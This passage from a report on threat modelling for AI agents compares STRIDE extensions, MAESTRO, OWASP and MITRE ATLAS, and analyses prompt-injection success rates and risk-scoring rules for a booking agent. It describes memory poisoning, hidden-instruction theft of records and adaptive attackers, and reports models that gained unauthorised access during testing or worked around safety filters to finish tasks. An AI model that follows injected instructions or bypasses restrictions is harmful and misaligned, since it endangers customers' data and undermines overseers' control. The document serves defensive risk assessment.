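Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on part of a set of about 1,200 synthetic examples. Before training, one model found only a prompt injection in a sample diagram. After training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. The models' error was up to three times as high on examples held back from training as on the training examples. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that this is a sign of overfitting, in which models learn quirks of the training examples that do not carry over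 to new ones. They conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but they do not report precision or recall, or compare ASTRIDE with plain STRIDE.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep six classes but redefine each one. Their framework, STRIDE-AI, also includes a scoring scale and a chatbot case study. It is separate from a 2021 method of the same name.

| STRIDE class | STRIDE-AI version | Example |
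|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offers free access to a well-known model and records the code that users submit |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants triggers in training data that later cause wrong classifications |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Nobody can trace a harmful output because someone disabled the logs |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reveal patient data from its training |
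| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs maximise the model's energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt makes a model produce content that its safety training forbids |

The mapping is useful to a team that trains or hosts a model, but several of its classes are narrower than STRIDE's. The theft of booking records takes data from a live database, so it is not model inversion. The query that pairs every booking with every other overloads the database rather than the model. A team that replaced STRIDE with this mapping could miss both threats, so it should use the two together.

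The STRIDE-AI procedure addresses shifting boundaries. The team first maps the data flows and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries". It then goes through the six revised classes at each boundary, builds attack trees and chooses controls.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it neglects attacks on machine learning, the unpredictable behaviour of agents and interactions among several agents. MAESTRO divides the technology into seven layers. The team looks for threats in each layer, then for threats that pass from one layer to another. The examples below apply the layers to the booking platform.

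| Layer | What it covers | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying language model | A flood of long emails uses up the developer's budget for model calls |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, memory and reference documents | A customer plants a false note in memory |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A malicious update to the email plug-in copies support mail |
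| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines that run the agent | An intruder on the workstation steals the agent's API key |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | A monitoring log exposes customers' personal data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply across the other layers, including security agents | An attacker deceives an AI email scanner that the developer has added |
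| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | Someone impersonates the agent and writes to customers |

MAESTRO's layers draw attention to components that a data flow diagram can hide. For example, the worked STRIDE table omitted the threat from the email plug-in, while MAESTRO lists supply chain attacks under layer 3.

Leath and Huang built MAESTRO's layers into a scanner called TITO and tried it on a representative agent with five tools. It identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. The main attack path ran from injected text in layer 1 through tool selection in layer 3 to outside systems in layer 4. They say STRIDE alone cannot provide this view, but they do not report what the scanner found without MAESTRO. Tracing an input through an ordinary diagram to an asset can also reveal such a path. Leath and Huang also have an interest in the result, since they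 built the scanner and Huang created MAESTRO.

Sorting threats by layer still produces inconsistent classifications. Leath and Huang put prompt injection in layer 1, while Bishop Fox puts an injection from a flight vendor in layer 7. Bishop Fox also puts an agent's excessive permissions in layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another.

### Catalogues of agent threats

OWASP's guide to agentic threats, version 1.1 of December 2025, follows no single method. OWASP says that STRIDE and similar methods come from traditional security and need additions for AI. It calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension but does not adopt it, because formal methods can deter newcomers and because MAESTRO also covers traditional machine-learning and application threats, while the guide concentrates on agents. OWASP instead looks for threats in a reference architecture and recommends that each team choose a method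 that suits its organisation.

The guide lists 17 threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse, untraceable actions and supply chain compromise, with suggested controls for each. The team answers a series of questions to find the relevant threats. If an agent relies on stored memory, for instance, the team considers memory poisoning. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly tells a travel agent's software that chartered flights are free until the software stores that false rule in its memory.

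Some entries cover people whom the STRIDE mapping treats only as outside parties. One is "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which an attacker exploits the limits of human reviewers. If the booking developer began approving every outgoing email, an attacker could flood the queue and hope for a careless approval. The mapping assigns only spoofing and repudiation to outside parties, and neither would prompt the team to consider this attack.

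OWASP's entries also overlap. The guide places agent hijacking, in which malicious data makes an agent take unintended actions, under both tool misuse and goal manipulation. Its summary of "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" describes harmful strategies that arise without direct malicious input, but a later description includes attackers who use prompt injection.

MITRE ATLAS is a more detailed catalogue. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines a tactic as an attacker's goal at some stage and a technique as a method of reaching it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, including new ones for agents. Vectra AI reports 16 tactics and 84 techniques by November and further additions in February 2026, so a team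 that uses ATLAS should record which version it used.

ATLAS also labels techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to study OpenClaw, the booking agent's software. It mapped patterns of behaviour to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely. A team that finds one may be able to block several attacks with a single control. But ATLAS catalogues attacks, so it gives little help with accidents. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also note that it contains no steps for carrying out an assessment.

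### Whether plain STRIDE is enough

One reply to these extensions is that STRIDE already works if the team writes its threats concretely. The worked table supports this view because it uses only the original classes and still includes six attacks by hidden text. People disagreed over how to label those attacks but could still describe the entry point, the affected component and the harm.

But whoever writes such a table must already know about prompt injection, as the failure of Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool on the mock bank's AI assistant suggests. A team using STRIDE asks how authorisation might fail, but the method does not include the fact that a sentence in an email can make it fail.

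In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) has the team apply STRIDE to the whole system and use eight further prompts for the parts that contain a language model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), answers that nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. Shostack calls these terms "prompts, rather than categories" because a specific threat may not fit neatly under any of them, and says that ordinary data flow diagrams need no extension.

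The over-reliance prompt could lead the booking developer to ask what happens if nobody checks a database command before it runs. An unchecked command could directly cause the accidental cancellation. Shostack rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use, and MAESTRO as very hard to learn, but he wrote PHANTOM-B and reports no trial of either.

### Evidence that extensions find more threats

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison. They studied AP2, a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments, and used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to perform a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five system designs. The five runs produced 124 entries. A second language model judged that these fully covered 19 of the catalogue's threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. None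 of the entries added a threat to the catalogue.

The result favours MAESTRO, but some of the difference may come from extra work rather than the method. Researchers built the catalogue through a detailed study of the protocol, while the STRIDE analysis consisted of five automated runs. Aviv and colleagues manually checked the matches that the model proposed, but not the threats it judged missing. Two outside experts later confirmed that the 16 threats were valid and distinct from the matched ones, but this does not establish that STRIDE-GPT had missed them all. Aviv and colleagues wanted to include ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI but found no public materials for reproducing either analysis.

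Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results of their three AI-specific methods with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant to the email and report system they studied. One method, based on STRIDE, covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection. ADMIn, which is organised around attacks on data, models and inputs, covered four, including prompt injection. ThreatFinderAI, which uses software and outside threat catalogues, also covered four, including prompt injection.

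The study covered only one system and had no plain STRIDE analysis for comparison, so it cannot show how much any of the methods added. It does show that an AI-specific version of STRIDE can still miss prompt injection. None of the three methods identified excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than is safe. On the booking platform, that would include the agent's ability to change any customer's booking without approval.

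## Rating impact and likelihood

The team can base much of a threat's impact rating on facts it can look up, such as how many records the agent can reach. Likelihood is harder to rate because it depends on attackers as well as the platform, and most published evidence covers only part of it.

### Defining impact levels

Van hamme and colleagues use three impact levels. Low impact means limited disruption, loss or damage to reputation, with a quick recovery. Moderate impact is noticeable and takes extra resources to repair. High impact means major disruption or significant losses, with recovery prolonged or perhaps impossible.

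The paper derives nine scenarios for the booking platform and rates the impact of eight as High. It rates the ninth, poisoning of the agent's long-term memory, as Moderate. The impact scale therefore barely separates the scenarios, and likelihood alone decides the order of the eight rated High.

The breadth of the scenarios is part of the cause. "Booking or invoice records corrupted" covers both a customer who tricks the agent into marking one invoice as paid and an agent that cancels every booking older than 90 days. Each scenario also takes the highest rating given to any source of the threat. Van hamme and colleagues rated malicious corruption of the database High and accidental corruption only Moderate, but they used the High rating to score the accidental cancellation, which gave it a risk of 6. With the Moderate rating, the same matrix would give 4.

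Levels defined by numbers separate threats better. The scale below is an example for a small business with 5,000 customers. A threat is rated at the highest level it reaches in any column.

| Level | Time to repair what can be repaired | Cost | Customers affected | What the agent's permissions would have to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An hour | Under $1,000 | Up to 10 | Changing one customer's records |
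| Moderate | A day | $1,000 to $10,000 | 11 to 100 | Reading or changing records up to a daily limit |
| High | A month | $10,000 to $100,000 | 101 to 1,000 | Changing many records with one command |
| Severe | Longer, or the business closes | Over $100,000 | More than 1,000 | Reading or changing the whole database |

On this scale, wrongly paying a $200 invoice is Low, stealing 30 customers' records is Moderate, mistakenly cancelling 400 bookings is High, and stealing the whole customer table is Severe. The time column counts only repairable damage because leaks are irreversible, and a scale that put all irreversible harm at the top would give one leaked phone number the same rating as 5,000.

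The permissions column helps the team estimate the most harm a threat could cause. The booking agent uses a login that can read every customer's data, so a successful theft could affect all 5,000 customers. If the developer replaced it with a login that could read only the records of the person who wrote the email, a theft could affect at most one customer, even if the agent followed hidden instructions just as often. The team should take the permissions from the running configuration.

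The maximum impact also depends on how long the agent can act before someone notices. If an agent can send one email a minute and a developer checks on it once a day, it could send 1,440 false messages before the developer sees any of them.

A company that runs agents for many businesses has to rate an attack's impact across all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. An attack that would be Moderate for one business could therefore be Severe for the platform's operator.

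### Typical and worst-case harm

The same threat can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose the booking agent has a 20% chance each year of running a faulty database command. In nine cases out of ten, the developer notices quickly and the mistake costs $500. In the tenth, the agent cancels thousands of bookings, which costs $100,000. The table shows the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, under four ways of rating the threat.

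| Impact used | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 20% × $500 | $100 |
| Worst case | 20% × $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Average | 20% × $10,450 | $2,090 |
| Two separate entries | (18% × $500) + (2% × $100,000) | $2,090 |

The worst-case row overstates the loss almost tenfold because it combines the cost of the rare event with the probability of any faulty command. People can easily make this mistake in a workshop, where they first agree how bad a threat could get and then ask how often "it" happens. The typical row understates the loss about twentyfold.

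The average gives the right expected loss but doesn't show the possibility of a $100,000 bill, which might close a small business. Separate entries for the typical and worst cases do show it, and each entry's impact and likelihood refer to the same event. The extra entry is worth adding when the two cases fall in different impact levels.

For deliberate attacks, the worst case that the permissions allow is often a reasonable basis for the impact rating, because a thief who can read the whole customer table has little reason to stop at 30 records. For accidents, it is usually too pessimistic, because nothing steers the agent towards the most damaging mistake.

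### Three quantities inside likelihood

Likelihood ratings often mix three quantities: how often someone attempts an attack, how often an attempt steers the agent, and how often a steered agent causes harm. Each quantity responds to different controls. The table gives made-up values for the theft of customer records by email.

| Quantity | Example value | A control that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per year (*n*) | 20 malicious emails | Accepting support mail only from registered customers |
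| Share of tries that steer the agent (*s*) | 5% | A detector for hidden instructions |
| Share of those successes that cause harm (*h*) | 50% | A list of approved email recipients |

The probability that one try causes harm is *p* = *s* × *h*, or 2.5%. The chance that a try causes no harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tries all cause none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one harmful event is therefore

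P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 20 malicious emails a year, the probability P of a theft that year is about 40%. One rater might call the threat unlikely after considering only the 5%, and another might call it near certain after considering the 20 emails, but neither would have estimated P.

The formula also shows that a control can lower the yearly probability without stopping any injections. If the list of approved recipients cuts *h* from 50% to 2%, *p* falls to 0.1% and the yearly probability to about 2%, even though hidden text still steers the agent in 5% of tries.

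The definition of each likelihood level should include the period and the amount of use. If the booking business grew until it received 200 malicious emails a year, the 40% chance would rise to more than 99%, even if the agent stayed the same. A usable definition might be "moderate: a 5% to 50% chance of at least one theft in a year with about 3,000 support emails, 20 of them malicious". If the number of emails changes, a later reader can see that the rating needs to be reviewed.

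For each route of attack, Van hamme and colleagues instead compare the attacker's capability with the skill the attack requires. They then estimate how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls, and look up the combined likelihood in a table. They drop attackers who lack a motive or a way in, but do not estimate how often the remaining ones try. A "high" therefore means that the attack would be easy for that attacker, not that a theft is probable this year. A reader who confuses the two may expect more incidents than occur.

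Accidents have the same three parts. For the mistaken cancellation, the team needs the number of database changes the developer requests, the share the agent gets wrong, and the share of wrong commands that run before anyone catches them. On the booking platform, the last share is close to 100% because no one approves the commands.

Published attack success rates, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal, can cover more than one of these quantities. One test might count a success when the model starts to follow the hidden instruction, and another only when the data has left the system. A team that used the stricter figure for *s* and then multiplied by *h* would count some failures twice and underestimate the likelihood.

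### Why real tries are not independent

The formula assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turned out. Some published tests make it possible to check this because they report success for both single tries and many tries at the same target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives such figures for an older model, and VentureBeat gives them for that model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, in a test where the agent operated a graphical interface. The last two rows come from the coding tests in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. All the figures are for models without added safeguards against injection.

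| Model | Success per try | Number of tries | Predicted if tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 68% (27 of 40 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78% (31 of 40 scenarios) |

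The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, and the gap is widest where there were many tries. The main reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each try has no chance of success in half of the scenarios and a 2% chance in the rest. The average is 1% per try, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of success after 100 tries. But attacks would succeed in only 43% of scenarios, because more tries don't help in the half where success is impossible.

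A team can't simply lower its estimates, though, because other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first. And a text that works on one agent will probably work on others with the same model and settings, so an operator with a thousand customers may see no thefts for a year and then hundreds in a day. The average number of thefts could be the same as with independent attacks, but there would be far more on the worst day.

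If a test reports results for about as many tries as the team expects, that figure is better than one the team calculates from a single try.

### Success rates for current models

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 gives unusually detailed figures for Fable 5.1. The figures are one version old, because Anthropic announced the model's successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

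Some tests used a fixed set of attacks, while others used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. The safeguards are "probes" that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a filter that blocked dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Tries per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
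|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (coding, tools, graphical interfaces) | Fixed, from public competitions | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | Not reported |
| Browser | Fixed, developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of tries; 10 of 110 scenarios | None |
| Graphical interface | Shade | 200 | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Coding | Shade | 200 | 9.26% of tries; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
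| Coding | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% of tries; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

The attack success rate per try ranges from less than 0.1% to almost 57% for the same model. Readers of a threat model therefore learn very little from "the vendor's attack success rate" unless it comes with the test, the number of tries and the safeguards.

A test result reported under one model's name may include another model's answers. Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity requests sent many of the coding prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the filter chose which requests it received. Customers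 get the two models together, so the combined figure is the relevant one for a risk rating.

The Gray Swan benchmark also allows some comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government institutes for AI security and with model developers. Its 37 scenarios include 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many different models. Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded 9.2% of the time against it, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash is older than Gemini 4, so its result may no longer represent Google's current models.

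Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.4% after one try and 4.8% after 15. OpenAI's July post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score so well that the tests no longer reveal much. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, through self-play, in which a system improves by practising against an opponent that is also learning.

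### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a model resists attacks that are already known. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated search and human testers to adapt their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training). The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them.

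The two versions of Shade show the same effect on newer models. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking and had no probes.

| Model | First version of Shade | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
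| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

The better attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 more than thirtyfold. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but less safe against the better one. A success rate therefore applies to a particular pairing of attacker and defence, and a team that chose a model from the middle column alone might have chosen badly.

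Anthropic considers these conditions harsher than real ones. Shade practised on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually do not know the details of their target, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly.

That objection is fair for many systems but weaker for the booking platform. An attacker could install a copy of OpenClaw with the same default settings, connect it to the same model and practise on it before sending a single email. The attacker would still have to guess the developer's own instructions and the database layout. A series of failed attacks might also go unnoticed, because the agent reads the support mail instead of the developer.

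The booking team could reasonably rate two kinds of attacker separately. A customer who copies a known attack from the internet is like the attacker in the fixed benchmark, where the success rate was about 1% after 15 tries. A competitor who practises on a private copy is closer to the attackers in the Shade coding tests, who eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Neither result applies exactly to an agent that reads email and runs shell commands, but they differ enough to justify separate ratings.

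The team should also check which safeguards apply. Anthropic says it runs its probes across many of its own products. A developer who reaches the model through OpenClaw should find out whether the probes run there too before using the lower figures.

### Attack maturity and incident reports

Test results help teams estimate how often an attack succeeds, but not how often attackers will try it. To estimate that, teams often look at what has happened elsewhere. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw uses the maturity of an attack technique as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. In MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, "demonstrated" means someone has made the technique work in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in an incident. MITRE labelled prompt injection and memory poisoning as demonstrated, and the theft of data through an agent's tools as realized.

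These labels are good evidence against a rating based on "nobody could do that", but much weaker evidence of how often an attack will happen. The investigation rests on four cases from January and February 2026, and security researchers carried out all four. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and obtained credentials through them. In another, researchers published a malicious add-on that recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Such cases show that an attack can work and roughly how many systems it might reach, but not how often criminals will try it against a small booking business.

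MITRE also suggests prioritizing the techniques that appear most often in its cases. But there are only four cases, so the counts depend heavily on what researchers were interested in at the time.

Similarly, an incident count doesn't give a likelihood without the number of tasks as a denominator. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. That would be a serious failure rate over 100,000 tasks but a tiny one over a billion.

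Counts also depend on how hard people look. Anthropic's July 2026 post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during testing. Anthropic found them by reviewing old test transcripts, which it did because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Before the review, anyone who counted published reports would have missed all three.

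Reports with a denominator are more useful because a team can use them to estimate how often something will happen. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model had worked around restrictions, such as safety filters, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). At that rate, an agent that produced 1,000 completions a day would do this less than once every ten days on average. The figure includes only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff may use agents differently from a booking business.

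The table sets out what each kind of evidence can contribute.

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own logs | Tries per year | Attacks that nobody recognised |
| Attacks on a test copy of the platform | Success rate and share that leads to harm | How often real attackers try |
| A developer's published success rates | Success rate for the model | The platform's own tools, permissions and controls |
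| Attack maturity | Whether success is possible | Frequency |
| Incident reports | What kinds of harm occur | Usually the number of tries or tasks |
| Expert judgement | Any of the three | A way to check the answer |

Tests on the team's own platform are usually the best source for the success rate, and its logs for the number of tries. A new platform has no logs, so the first estimate of tries will be a guess. The team can write the guess as a range and work out P at both ends. With *p* at 2.5%, a range of 5 to 50 malicious emails a year gives a probability of between 12% and 72%. If both ends fall in the same likelihood level, the uncertainty doesn't affect the rating. Here they fall in different levels, so the team should record that the rating depends on the number of tries, which has not been measured.

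### How quickly a likelihood rating ages

Attackers' costs can change within weeks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

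Such a change mostly affects the number of tries. If a team estimated 20 malicious emails a year in August, its likelihood score could be too low by November even if it had measured the success rate perfectly. The change can also affect the comparison of skill and capability that Van hamme and colleagues use. They rate a malicious customer's capability as low, but that rating may no longer fit a customer with a cheap AI agent.

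The model also changes quickly. Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Teams should therefore record the date, model version and main assumptions with each likelihood rating, along with the events that would make them revisit it, such as a new model, a new tool or a published attack on the same platform.

### When the attacker responds to the defence

A more basic objection is that likelihood may not be a property of a threat. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued this in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). In the title's formula, which was used to decide how to protect American infrastructure, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox objected that intelligent attackers choose their targets partly based on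 vulnerability and consequence. The probability of an attack therefore depends on the defender's choices, and an analyst cannot estimate it beforehand and multiply it by the other two as if it were fixed.

For example, suppose an attacker of the booking platform can plant hidden text in an email, which works 40% of the time, or on a web page, which works 10% of the time. The team expects 90% of attacks to come by email, so it calculates an overall success rate of (0.9 × 40%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 37%. It then adds a filter that cuts the success rate of email attacks to 5%. If the team still assumes that 90% of attacks come by email, it calculates a new overall rate of 5.5%. But attackers who find that email rarely works will move to web pages, where they succeed 10% of the time. The filter lowers the overall rate from 37% to 10%, but 10% is nearly twice what the team calculated.

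Cox also pointed out that the three terms can be correlated, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. For example, half of all booking platforms might have a filter that always works while the other half have none, and attackers might attack half of the platforms. Multiplying the two averages gives a successful attack on 25% of platforms. But if attackers can tell which platforms lack the filter, they will attack only those, and the true figure is 50%.

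A team can rate likelihood for a specific attacker and route. For example, it can test how likely other customers' records are to leave the platform if a malicious customer sends hidden instructions by email. The answer doesn't depend on how many customers are malicious or what else they might try. It helps the team compare two controls on the same route, even if nobody can predict how often attacks will come.

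Conditional ratings resolve Cox's objection only if the team reassesses the other routes after each change. Van hamme and colleagues do this by assuming that an attacker takes the easiest remaining path. Sandboxing the shell commands therefore did not lower their rating for the data theft, though it would have lowered it a lot if they had rated only the shell route.

The reply helps less when comparing different attackers. A competitor may have a better chance of success per try than a customer but try far less often, and a conditional rating leaves out how often each one tries. To rank the two, the team still needs to estimate the number of tries, allowing for what each attacker would do after seeing the defence.

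The objection mostly doesn't apply to accidents, since a faulty database command isn't aimed at the weakest control. The distinction between accidents and attacks is a little less clear for agents. In the rare cases that Anthropic's monitoring found, the model worked around a restriction to finish its user's task. A team that blocks one tool should therefore check whether the agent can reach the same result with another, even when no attacker is involved.

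## Combining the ratings into one risk level

After rating a threat's likelihood and impact, a team needs a rule for combining the two ratings into one risk level. Scores from different rules can't be compared directly. A score of 9 is the highest possible in the method of Van hamme and colleagues but only Medium in STRIDE-AI. It is also the lowest score that *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) gives to any of ten threats to an agent that monitors computer networks.

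### Multiplying two scores

In STRIDE-AI, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply a likelihood score (L) by an impact score (I), each from 1 to 5:

R = L × I

Likelihood 1 means that an attack needs significant resources and no public tools exist for it. Likelihood 5 means that automated tools exist and the attacker needs minimal expertise, as with direct prompt injection. Impact 1 means a negligible loss of quality, and impact 5 means a catastrophic outcome, such as a leak of personal data. The risk level is Low if likelihood times impact is 5 or less, Medium from 6 to 11, High from 12 to 19, and Critical at 20 or more.

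| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 5 | 5 Low | 10 Medium | 15 High | 20 Critical | 25 Critical |
| Likelihood 4 | 4 Low | 8 Medium | 12 High | 16 High | 20 Critical |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 Low | 6 Medium | 9 Medium | 12 High | 15 High |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 Low | 4 Low | 6 Medium | 8 Medium | 10 Medium |
| Likelihood 1 | 1 Low | 2 Low | 3 Low | 4 Low | 5 Low |

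The 25 cells contain only 14 distinct products. Ten cells are Low, seven are Medium, five are High and three are Critical.

A threat with likelihood 1 scores at most 5, so it can never be rated above Low. The scale's example of such a threat is weight poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. Even a catastrophic case would score lower than a threat with likelihood 2 and impact 3.

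A Low rating may be reasonable for the booking platform, because the developer rents the model and can do little to protect its weights. A company that hosts a model for thousands of customers has more reason to worry, and could require a review of every threat with impact 5, whatever its score.

The rating could also change quickly. If someone released an automated tool that let beginners poison weights, the rating for a catastrophic case would rise from 5 to 25.

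Teams should check the cut-offs as carefully as the scores. The text of the STRIDE-AI paper rates scores of 20 or more as Critical, but the caption to its matrix reads "Scores >20 are Critical." In the paper's case study, a malicious email made a chatbot follow an attacker's commands. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz gave this a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, and rated the resulting score of 20 as Critical. Under the caption's rule, that score would have no level, because High stops at 19.

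### Adding and averaging

DREAD rates a threat on five factors: damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker would find the weakness). According to the database security company Cyral, the original version scored each factor from 1 to 10, always gave discoverability a 10, and divided the total by five. The fixed 10 adds two points to every average, which makes 2.8 the lowest possible result but doesn't change how the threats rank.

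The scores below are made up to show how the average behaves.

| Threat to the booking platform | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that erases every booking but is almost impossible to carry out | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.4 |
| An email that makes the agent misspell the sender's name | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
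| An attack that is moderately easy and moderately harmful | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6.8 |

Averaging lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another, so the first two threats score close to the third, even though one of them is almost impossible and the other almost harmless. The gap would be wider if the team averaged the two harm factors (damage and affected users), averaged reproducibility and exploitability, and multiplied the two results. The first two threats would then each score 10 out of 100, and the third would score 36.

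Adding the ratings can also rank two threats in the opposite order from multiplying them. A threat with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has a sum of 6 and a product of 5, while one with likelihood 2 and impact 3 has a sum of 5 and a product of 6. The probabilities and costs that the levels stand for determine which order matches the expected losses.

Cyral also describes a later version of DREAD that scores each factor from 1 to 3, lets discoverability vary and classifies threats by their total. In the original, two of the varying factors measured harm and two measured ease of attack. Letting discoverability vary adds a third measure of ease, so a team that switched versions could rank the same threats differently without learning anything new about them.

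Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* dates DREAD to the early days of Microsoft's security campaigns and calls it "not a very good way" to prioritise issues. The post says a ranking system should, among other things, reduce arguments, lead raters to agree and produce ratings that rarely change. EC-Council's *What Is the DREAD Model?* (2022) says Microsoft later abandoned DREAD over concerns about its subjectivity, but that small businesses, large companies and the military still used it.

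The blog post mentions an alternative called a "bug bar", a list that assigns a severity to each kind of flaw in advance. The booking developer might list any flaw that lets a stranger obtain other customers' records as Critical. The team then argues about severity once, when it writes the list, though people can still disagree about which entry a new flaw matches.

### Multiplying three factors

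Zambare and colleagues add a third score, exploitability (E), to likelihood (P) and impact (I):

R = P × I × E

Each of the three scores runs from 1 to 3, so the 27 possible combinations give ten distinct products between 1 and 27. P is the probability of the threat occurring "under operational or adversarial conditions". E measures how easily an attacker could exploit the threat, given the system's exposure, the access required and the complexity of the attack.

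The definitions of P and E overlap. An attack that needs little access and little skill is more likely to occur, so a rater may already have given it a higher P. Multiplying by E then counts ease of attack twice. If ease of attack alone determines P, a trivial threat that is easy to carry out (P = 3, I = 1, E = 3) scores 9, while a severe one that is hard to carry out (P = 1, I = 3, E = 1) scores 3. Without E, both would score 3.

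The third factor strongly affects the study's ranking. The table shows four of the ten threats, with the product of likelihood and impact added for comparison.

| Threat | P | I | E | P × I | P × I × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
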